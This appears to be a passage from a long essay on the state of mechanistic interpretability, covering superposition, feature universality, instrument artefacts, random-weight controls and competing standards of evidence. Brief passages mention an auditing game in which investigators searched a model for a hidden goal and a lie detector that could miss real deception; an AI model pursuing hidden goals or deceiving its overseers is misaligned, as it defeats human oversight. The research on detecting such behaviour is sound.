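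Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not in its neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more, and that compressing features everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more capacity than the compression saved. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's weights finds fewer active parts in the neuron blocks than there are neurons, whereas superposition there should produce more. If she is right, people who interpret neurons and people who train sparse autoencoders on the stream could both be using suitable tools.

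In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, the amount Goodfire had allowed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
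|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number of neurons in that share grows about 20-fold. The group also questions Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8 per cent of active neurons kept, because Goodfire left untouched one expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the procedure keeps about 18 per cent.

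Neurons in an expert seem to respond to only a few kinds of token, but the router sorts the tokens before the expert receives them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it is sorting.

These results do not show that each neuron has several meanings, because a larger model stores more information and could use more neurons per token even if each had only one meaning. The group also says it has yet to test the 90 per cent claim. Still, 286,000 neurons for one token are far too many for a person to read, so the results are relevant to whether understanding individual neurons would let anyone predict what the whole network does.

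Better-known researchers have also had reservations. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changes the larger picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's claim about neurons could both be right, just as biologists knew that tissue consists of cells long before they knew how most cells work. Cammarata says that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

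### Do the same units form elsewhere?

Curve detectors come in families, so it is easy to show that features recur within one network. Olah and colleagues use the term "universality" for the claim that features also recur across networks. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs, including AlexNet. They also saw a few such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual image collection. They described this evidence as anecdotal.

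Earlier studies had found that the activations of neurons in different networks are often correlated, but correlation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. A fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would respond similarly to most photographs, even though they detect different features. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise several features fully, find each in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them.

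A search for the same units in different networks may fail even when the networks behave alike. The counting network and the difference network give the same output for all four combinations of two on-off inputs. The counting network has one neuron that counts how many inputs are on and another that responds when both are on. The difference network has one neuron for each input being on alone. Every neuron has a clear role, but no role appears in both networks.

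Trained networks differ most clearly in their level of detail. Cammarata's larger image networks divide cars more finely than the smaller ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that as language models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into more specific features, and others stayed the same or came and went without a clear pattern. The "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues had imagined would need different entries for networks of different sizes, whereas the chemical periodic table has one entry for iron, however large the sample.

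Another problem is that sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Each run might be finding a different part of a much longer list of real features, or each might be dividing the activations in its own way, which would be far worse for the idea of a natural unit.

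Neurons don't vary like this, but the consistency sometimes cited in their favour is only weak evidence that they are natural units. Two people who open the same model will find the same neurons because they have the same file, just as two people with the same ruler will mark out the same square millimetres. A fairer test would be to train the model again from a new starting point and check whether the same neurons appear, which they may not.

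Animal brains provide the most demanding test, since nobody trained them on labelled photographs. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors. Some told Olah and colleagues that brains might also contain high-low frequency detectors. Finding those would be stronger evidence, because the prediction would have come from an artificial network. Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues reported something similar in 2023. They trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, used it to design images that should excite particular neurons, and confirmed in live mice that the images did so. For some neurons, one part of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain a texture in any position. In natural images, the border between the two parts tended to follow the edges of objects where fine detail met coarse. This resembles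 the feature in InceptionV1 but doesn't match it exactly, and we would most expect brains and networks to agree in low-level vision.

### Findings that would rule out a single unit

Some results could show that no single kind of part is as basic to networks as the cell is to biology. The simplest would be that arbitrary parts do as well as the favoured ones. If people could describe randomly chosen directions as briefly as neurons, and predict as much from the descriptions, then the clarity of the descriptions would come from the people who wrote them.

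Another possibility is that different components of a model need different units, as Linsefors's position already implies. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, forecasts that researchers will use neurons for the blocks that contain them, a different method for the residual stream, and a third that splits up weights for attention. Biologists also study different tissues in different ways, treating blood as cells and bone partly as mineral.

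Single directions might also be the wrong units, because a direction measures only how much of one thing is present, and some properties take several numbers to describe. Goodfire has found image models in which a rabbit occupies a space of a few dimensions, with the ears in one region and the face in another. When a film shows a wolf walking, the activations in such a space move in step with the animal. Curve detectors provide some evidence of this too. A curve whose angle falls between those of two detectors activates both, so the angle can be read only from the family as a whole. A list of single directions would split such a space into parts, and two autoencoders could split it differently without either being wrong.

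The most convincing evidence would come from experiments in which one group divides a model into neurons, another divides the same model into learned features, and each predicts what happens when someone changes the model's activations in ways neither group chose. If the neuron group predicted clearly better on one model after another, Cammarata would have a strong case. If both groups predicted equally well and their parts did not correspond, the choice between them would be a matter of convenience. Shone and Dunlap's steering tests, in which neurons did about as well as trained methods, are an early result of this kind, though the researchers chose the changes themselves.

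## Telling a discovery from an artefact of the instrument

Through their microscopes, anatomists of the early nineteenth century saw tiny globules that were not actually in the tissue. The evidence that these globules were a natural unit of tissue looked good, because muscle, nerve and other tissues all seemed to consist of them and several observers confirmed the finding.

### Globules under the microscope

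In 1817 Everard Home, relying on the observations of a Mr Bauer, told the Royal Society that the finest threads of muscle were strings of blood globules. According to *The Croonian Lecture*, a paper on muscle, Bauer also found that muscle fibres were built like nerve fibres and differed only in the size of their globules. In *On the Elementary Structure of the Muscular Fibre* (1837), the surgeon Frederic Skey names five French authorities who agreed with Home. In 1823 one of them, Henri Milne-Edwards, described all tissues as made of globules about 0.003 millimetres across (Bracegirdle, *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, 1977).

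Bracegirdle attributes the globules that observers reported to light spreading out as it passed through a small aperture in the microscope. A simple lens brings different colours to different points, and does the same with rays passing through its edge and its middle, which blurs the image. Makers placed the aperture behind the lens to block the outer rays. This reduced the blur, but the spreading of the light limited the detail the microscope could show.

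Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, found a way to combine two corrected lenses without bringing the blur back. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published what they saw in a range of tissues. They found no globules. Muscle consisted of continuous fibres crossed by fine parallel lines.

Bracegirdle later photographed modern specimens through a microscope built for Lister in 1826, and the lines in muscle showed clearly. This supports Hodgkin and Lister, though not conclusively. The modern specimens were stained, unlike theirs, and the one surviving lens is low-power and doesn't follow Lister's improved design.

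A sharper picture can still be wrong, so Skey looked for the cause of the old mistake. He put blood and muscle threads in the same field of view and found that a blood globule was about as wide as three threads, so the threads could not be strings of such globules. He also noticed that threads looked more beaded where the cross-lines were strong. In cod and haddock, whose cross-lines are very fine, the threads were smooth. Skey concluded that the beads were dents left by the cross-lines. If he was right, the mistake came partly from the specimen as well as from the lens. The philosopher Ian Hacking writes in *Microscopes* that serious debate about globules continued into the 1860s.

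### Hacking's grounds for belief

Hacking's *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, develops an argument he published in 1981 as "Do We See Through a Microscope?" He thinks microscopists rarely rely on optical theory to decide what is real. Before Ernst Abbe explained how a microscope forms an image, biologists already trusted much of what they saw through it, often rightly.

One reason to believe what a microscope shows is that people can act on what they see. Hacking advises, "don't just peer: interfere". A microscopist injecting fluid into part of a cell can watch the glass needle pierce the cell wall and the fluid ooze out of its tip. The needle is an ordinary object the microscopist made, and it meets the cell wall where the image shows the wall to be.

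Another reason to believe that a feature is real is that instruments working on different physical principles agree on it. Hacking gives an example from his first laboratory experience, in which an electron microscope showed small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts of the electron beam. The researchers mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that they could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed them by the light it gave off. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes had produced identical false patterns.

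Hacking also argues from how the grid is made. Manufacturers draw it large, with letters, then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. People see the drawn letters through any kind of microscope. Hacking finds it impossible to seriously doubt that the tiny grid has that structure, because people made it that way.

He does not claim that any of this is conclusive. Dark patches on a hot road may look like puddles from several positions and still be an illusion. Agreement also does not establish what the dots are. Hacking notes that biochemists would have to determine that, because microscopy alone could not.

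### Van Fraassen's answer

Bas van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, defends a more cautious view of science called constructive empiricism. It holds that a good theory has to be right about what people can observe with their unaided senses. Scientists may use a theory that mentions things too small to see without believing those things exist. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because someone could travel there and look, but a paramecium does not, because nobody can shrink to its size.

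Van Fraassen describes a microscope as an engine that produces new things to look at and need not be a window on a hidden world. He compares its images to rainbows. A rainbow is public, since a camera can record it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and two people standing apart see it in different places. A tree's reflection in a lake is also public, and we can compare it with the tree, but we can't compare a microscope's image with the specimen in that way. Van Fraassen grants that the image, unlike a rainbow, might be a picture of a real object, and argues only that science doesn't oblige us to believe it is.

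Van Fraassen had replied to Hacking in 1985, and *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (Kusch, 2015) summarises the exchange. He answered the argument from agreement by saying that people may have adjusted one microscope until its images matched another's, in which case the match is no coincidence. The instruments might also agree because they received the same input, which does not show that either image is accurate. He found the argument from the grid circular. We know that shrinking preserved the letters partly because microscopes show them, so we can't use the letters to prove that microscopes are accurate. He did not reply to the argument from intervention.

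Kusch thinks these replies succeed but notes that most readers, including Hacking, were unconvinced. The philosopher William Seager calls the replies formally correct but fundamentally unsatisfying. The point about adjustment is the most useful in practice, because people can investigate whether instruments were adjusted to agree. Skaer, for example, expected the fluorescent images to contradict those from the electron microscope, so probably nobody had tuned the two to agree about dense bodies.

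### Applying the tests to a network

A network's activations clearly exist, since a researcher can print them, but descriptions such as "this direction represents Texas" are open to doubt. Someone as cautious as van Fraassen could use that description to predict the model's answers without believing that the network contains a Texas feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites van Fraassen in support of a similar position, treating explanations as useful models that enable prediction, manipulation and control.

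Agreement between methods is harder to judge in interpretability than in Skaer's experiment. An electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope have little in common besides the specimen. But a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder may use the same activations, recorded on the same text, and the same language model may label their results. If every violent passage in that text comes from a news report, both tools may find a direction for news that looks like a direction for violence.

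Two methods are independent here if they would be unlikely to give the same result when the finding is false. Suppose each method has a 10 per cent chance of showing a feature that isn't there. The chance that both show it is about 1 per cent if their errors have unrelated causes. If the errors have one shared cause, the chance is still 10 per cent, and the second method adds nothing. The anatomists who confirmed Home's globules added no evidence for them if their lenses had the same faults.

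Van Fraassen's worry about adjustment applies literally to natural language autoencoders, because the network that checks the descriptions was trained on those same descriptions. The evidence for curve detectors is closer to Hacking's ideal of independent evidence. Researchers used photographs, drawings and the incoming weights, and an unrepresentative set of photographs could not by itself explain why the weights lie along an arc. These sources are only partly independent, though, because the researchers had also used images to identify the simpler detectors that the weights come from.

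Researchers can make their own version of Hacking's grid by planting known structure in a network or its data and checking whether a tool finds it. Van Fraassen's charge of circularity has little force here, because the researchers created the structure and so know it without relying on the tool. When Korznikov and colleagues tried this, sparse autoencoders missed most of the planted features, which is a reason to distrust them as instruments.

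Intervention is also a weaker test for models than it was for cells. Hacking's needle does not depend on the microscope, whereas a researcher who patches or steers a model usually gets the direction from the tool under test. If the output changes, the direction can affect the model, but the model may not rely on it in normal use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study in which patching part of an activation changed the output by activating a different pathway from the one under investigation.

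### Saliency maps from random weights

A network with random weights makes a good control because it has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing. If a tool gives the same result on both, that result is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this control on saliency maps, which mark the pixels most important to a prediction. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Maps based on plain gradients changed. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the layers, hardly changed when the later layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects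 in a picture without using a network.

An attribution map can look right even when the model's weights are meaningless. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel of a five-pixel image by a weight and adds the results. With a black baseline, integrated gradients scores each pixel as its brightness times its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
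| Trained weights | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Score with trained weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Random weights | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Score with random weights | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

If the maps show only the size of each score, both models' maps highlight the two bright pixels equally, because the shape comes from the image. With the signs included, the maps are exact opposites.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in this way to an early version of the results, objecting that the analysis had ignored the signs of the scores and had counted pixels that scored zero only because they matched the baseline. After they corrected for both, the scores from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The reply is stronger for the scores than for the pictures, since a person looking at an unsigned map may still see a convincing outline.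 Passing the control also shows only that the map depends on the weights, and it may still be a poor guide to them.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem with automatic scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with weights randomised in several ways. They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations and how well machine-written descriptions of the features predicted when they were active. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models.

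The text itself can explain much of this. A random transformer still receives real sentences, and it turns each word into its own list of numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active only on "Thursday". The description "the word Thursday" will score very well, although the model has learned nothing about days of the week.

Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random models along with measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not conclude that the features of trained models are illusions. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random version of their one-layer model in 2023. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had produced richer structure than the text alone would supply. Both results can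 be right, because an average score may hide a difference that a person notices when reading the features. But a high average score on a trained model is weak evidence unless a random model scores clearly lower.

Researchers can also keep the network and change the sample of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes this control for scores given to single weights. Some of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between weights, and the rest is chance variation between samples:

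reliability = real spread / (real spread + chance spread)

If the two are equal, the reliability is ½. Reliability was around 0.85 to 0.90 for the weight-sparse models and barely half for an ordinary dense model. The instability also made the dense models look more interpretable than they were. A good score for a dense model's weight may therefore depend heavily on which passages the researchers happened to use.

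### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 tests on a brain with no activity will produce about 50 false alarms.

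*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the main patterns of activation in each layer and the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, although the researchers expected none to survive a correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

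The probe's success is harder to dismiss than the salmon result, because random BERT does receive the words of the review, whereas the salmon's brain held no information about the photographs. Even a scrambled record of "terrible" can still help a probe predict a bad review. The probe does detect information that is present in BERT, but it would be wrong to conclude that BERT had computed the sentiment.

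Researchers can check whether a finding is an artefact by comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with chance. Suppose a probe gets 85 per cent right on a trained network and averages 70 per cent on 99 random copies, with a range of 64 to 76. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would rank first only 1 time in 100. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but training accounts for only about 15 of the 35 points by which the probe beats a coin toss. When researchers applied a test of this kind to probing, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

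Comparison with random weights sets a low bar, as the paper notes, since almost any trained network differs from a random one in some way. The paper suggests more specific controls. For example, randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on that block, and a partly trained copy helps to show when the structure appeared. Neuroscientists could not easily run such controls on a brain.

A second objection is that some findings could not arise in a random network. A random model does not output "Austin" when asked about Dallas, so there is no correct answer to trace. This objection holds for some claims about behaviour, but not for the methods as a whole. The paper cites studies in which searches for circuits, and for matches between a network and a proposed algorithm, also produced explanations of random networks.

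### Two circuits for one behaviour

More data and better controls will not help if several explanations fit the available observations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and describes it as the deeper problem.

An artefact can arise from simple observation. Of the four labelled passages used earlier to train a probe, the two violent ones had activations (A, B) of (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the two non-violent ones had (1, 2) and (1, 3). The rule "A is greater than B" classifies all four correctly, and so does "A is greater than 1.5". But a new passage with activations (3, 4) would be classified as non-violent by the first rule and violent by the second.

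Interventions can leave the same kind of doubt. Consider a network with two on-off inputs and three neurons:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Q = ReLU(x₁)

R = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its score is P + Q − R, and it answers "yes" if the score is above ½.

| Inputs | P | Q − R | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

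One researcher sets Q and R to zero, sees that every answer stays the same, and reports that the network uses P to detect when both inputs are on. Another sets P to zero, also sees no change, and reports that the network uses Q to copy the first input and R to cancel it when the second is off. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and each researcher's experiment shows that the other's circuit is unnecessary.

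The paper calls this overdetermination, because two causes are each enough to produce the result. It recommends running more interventions on the network, and targeting them better. Setting all three neurons to zero changes the last answer to "no", so the two routes together matter. Recording the score as well as the answer also helps, since the full network scores 2 on the last row and either circuit alone scores 1. The correct explanation is that the network has two routes and either is sufficient.

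The paper recommends addressing the ambiguity in simple observation by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by preferring the smallest. Preferring the smallest would be a poor choice for the three-neuron network, where the smallest circuit is P alone. Someone who relied on that circuit would wrongly expect removing P to change the answer.

It is uncertain how often large models are like this. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. In language models, later parts sometimes compensate when researchers remove earlier ones, which suggests that larger networks also have spare routes. But someone who believes there is one true explanation can answer that when two explanations fit equally well, researchers need another experiment. Someone who only wants a useful model can accept either circuit, unless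 they need to predict what happens when part of the network fails.

### Five principles and the Texas step

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism, drawing on similar problems in neuroscience. We can apply them to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas before it answers "Austin".

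Hu and colleagues first warn that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. Lindsey and colleagues got the Texas features from a cross-layer transcoder, holding attention fixed, and grouped them by hand. A second team could look for the same step using single neurons or a separate transcoder for each layer.

**The unit of explanation is a hypothesis.** The step might belong to a few features, to neurons or to a pattern across a whole layer. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still work out what an animal's task involved after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. The matching experiment would remove the Texas features and test whether a probe can still identify the state.

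Information can be present in a model without being used. In the Texas step, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the Texas information.

**Causal relevance is distinct from causal role.** The rest of the model might use the features to identify the state under discussion, or the features might only make the names of that state's cities more likely. Both accounts predict that the swap will produce "Sacramento". They differ on a prompt that asks for the state's postal abbreviation, where only the first predicts "CA". Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to illustrate the danger of confusing relevance with role. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song because it also disturbs other regions, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

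**Knowing what the parts do does not show how they are organised.** The attribution graph showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakens both routes at their start, so it can't show how much each contributes. Researchers studying movement planning in mice faced a similar question about the two halves of the brain. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered its pattern, but it did not when they silenced both, which suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. For Haiku, researchers would need to block each route separately, and then both together.

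Researchers should repeat the experiments with other states, wordings and models to see what stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the steps of a computation can remain fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. They also cite a finding that separately trained autoencoders may disagree about individual features yet agree on the wider space those features occupy. Explanations may therefore need to describe the steps or the space rather than individual features. For example, another model might have no feature that matches Haiku's Texas features and still identify the state before naming its capital.

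## How far interpretability has become a science, and what its researchers now aim at

Hu and colleagues proposed rules of inference because interpretability researchers have no accepted set. The historian Thomas Kuhn described fields like this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A mature science has a paradigm, an achievement such as Newton's mechanics that researchers treat as a model for further work. Without a paradigm, researchers disagree about what they are studying, which methods to use and what counts as a good result. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when each school favoured the observations its own theory explained best and every author started again from the foundations.

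In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm. Researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features existed. They also often lacked the words to state their doubts precisely, for example to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to track the object.

Researchers also lacked a shared way to judge results. Those trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a standard test that gives each method a score. Those who studied how people use computers tended to prefer user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed the standard of natural science, making claims about a network that an experiment could prove false. They meant their claims about features, circuits and universality partly as advice on how to study networks, so their essay was also an attempt to supply a paradigm.

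### The three standards in 2026

Benchmarks are now common, but scores can improve without anyone learning much. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them mainly by how closely they reproduced activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team admitted that it didn't know what a lower but still substantial reconstruction error meant, or how low the error needed to be. It learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes.

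Researchers like summary statistics because they are easy to defend, according to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Anthropic's team publishes. Someone who presents data in a common format seems at worst to be doing ordinary science. People in a mature field know the pitfalls of the usual numbers, but those in a young field don't yet know which numbers to use, and a familiar format can hide the complexity they are trying to study.

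Researchers also often use their own team's tests, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey did for the J++ lens, so different groups lack a common measure.

Auditing games come closer to a benchmark for understanding. Google DeepMind praises one in which investigators searched a model for a hidden goal. But the investigators were given a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning methods amounted to an elaborate text search. Any such test can measure the wrong skill. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception.

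User studies have the opposite weakness, since people may like an explanation that is unrelated to the computation, as they did in the Frogger experiment. Been Kim of Google DeepMind measured performance instead. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Kim had chess grandmasters learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without verbal explanations. Their puzzle scores improved, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the program's moves. It was hard to tell how complete this understanding was, because a player can learn to find good moves without being able to say what makes them good.

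Interpretability has had its clearest successes by the standard of natural science. Gao and colleagues predicted that their model would make mistakes on long nested lists before they observed any. Cammarata withdrew his own published reading of the car circuit after finding that no later neuron used the supposed car feature. A falsifiable claim should be withdrawn when the evidence contradicts it. But this correction took more than six years even though the network's weights were available all along, which shows that researchers can leave testable claims untested.

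Critics also want predictions about harder cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts had produced Goodfire's evidence that neurons are readable. Because a theory is most useful when it predicts something new, testingthewaters proposed tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggested a minimum standard, that an explanation should help people predict the model's behavior better than they could by reading the prompt.

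### A natural science of mathematical objects

Neural networks are an unusual subject to hold to the standard of natural science. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability "the strange science". A network is made by people and is abstract, like the systems mathematicians prove theorems about. Yet researchers mostly study it by observation and experiment, as physicists and biologists study the natural world.

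A physicist observes a falling stone and looks for an equation, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the equations and runs experiments to find out what they do together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this researcher to a physicist who can see and move every atom but can't explain the system the atoms form.

Interpretability researchers cite a well-known warning from neuroscience that complete data may not be enough to understand a system. In 2016, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated computer chip running video games. They could record everything and disable any transistor, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. A neural network is harder to study than the chip in one respect, because there is no engineer's design to check the answer against.

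Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond by defining more strictly what a good explanation is. It must be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

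An explanation of the counting network can be behaviourally faithful but explanatorily unfaithful. Suppose someone says that the network measures the gap between its two inputs, as the difference network does. This gives the right answer in all four on-off cases. But when both inputs are on, the explanation predicts activations of 0 and 0, whereas the counting network's are 2 and 1.

Such a standard is useful only if people can understand the faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning those that do well on new data by using real patterns. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if it is false. According to Newsroom America, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand,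 though he hopes that new tools could break these solutions into manageable pieces.

### Three communities and their vocabularies

Some of the disagreement about standards comes from the field's history. Language researchers such as Hewitt and Liang wanted to know which grammatical properties a model represents and took their categories from linguistics. The people who developed LIME and SHAP wanted to help someone who had to trust or contest a prediction, so they drew on user studies and on rules for dividing credit fairly.

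A third community, which wanted to reverse engineer networks, formed around the online journal Distill. The journal published *Zoom In* as part of a series of short articles and invited commentary, and Olah and colleagues asked interested readers to join the project through its chat group. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues, then at Anthropic, compared "mechanistic interpretability" to the work of a programmer who turns machine code back into readable source code.

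The three communities used some of the same words to mean different things. In a SHAP analysis, a feature is an input, such as income, whereas in *Zoom In* it is something the network represents. A LIME explanation is faithful if it matches the model's outputs near one input, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would count that only as behavioural faithfulness.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has no agreed meaning. Google DeepMind uses it for any work that explains a model's behaviour using its internals, and classifies related work by whether it explains behaviour and whether it uses internals.

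| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Work with model internals, such as a misuse probe |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a chain of thought | Ordinary machine learning |

Research with sparse autoencoders is mechanistic interpretability by this definition, but it may not be by the 2021 definition, because the copies contain large errors and the features describe what a model represents rather than how it computes.

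Separate communities may also have been slow to learn from one another's mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency maps against networks with random weights in 2018, but Heap and colleagues still had to recommend making that check routine for autoencoders in 2025.

The divisions between research groups have since weakened. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and universities including Harvard and MIT. A paradigm provides, among other things, a shared list of problems, though researchers can agree on what is unsolved and still disagree about how to solve it.

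### The case for complete understanding

Elhage and colleagues gave a practical reason for reverse engineering language models. Makers and users were still discovering new abilities and harmful behaviours in the models years after training. With a full account of the computations, researchers might explain known problems, find unknown ones, and even anticipate problems in models not yet built.

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in 10 million, a test of a million random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to estimate such risks without waiting for a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out the plan in four steps.

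1. Watch training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Give the program a description of the likely inputs and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

This would bring interpretability closer to mathematics than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description suggests. Winer calls it a hoped-for pipeline, and researchers still have to develop its parts.

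Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that a fundamental science of neural networks is possible. Researchers can inspect every weight and repeat any experiment, and biologists have made great progress without being able to do either. Models also seem to represent what they learn in orderly ways. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Goodfire expects AI agents to take over much of the labour. It also points out that the field is young and small, and Goodfire's chief executive guesses that it has fewer than 150 full-time researchers.

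These reasons justify further research more than they justify expecting complete success. Jonas and Kording also had full access to their chip. Biologists have made progress without a complete account of any animal, and finding the tree of life in Evo 2 doesn't explain how the model uses it. Goodfire itself says that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain. Cammarata's later claim that networks are "already clean" is more confident and has attracted attention beyond the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

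### Google DeepMind's case for whatever works

Google DeepMind's team once also aimed to reverse engineer models, but was disappointed by the results, including its own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made causal experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be easy to interpret remained too expensive to compete with leading ones. The most important behaviour now came from agents that write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and existing methods did not work well on them.

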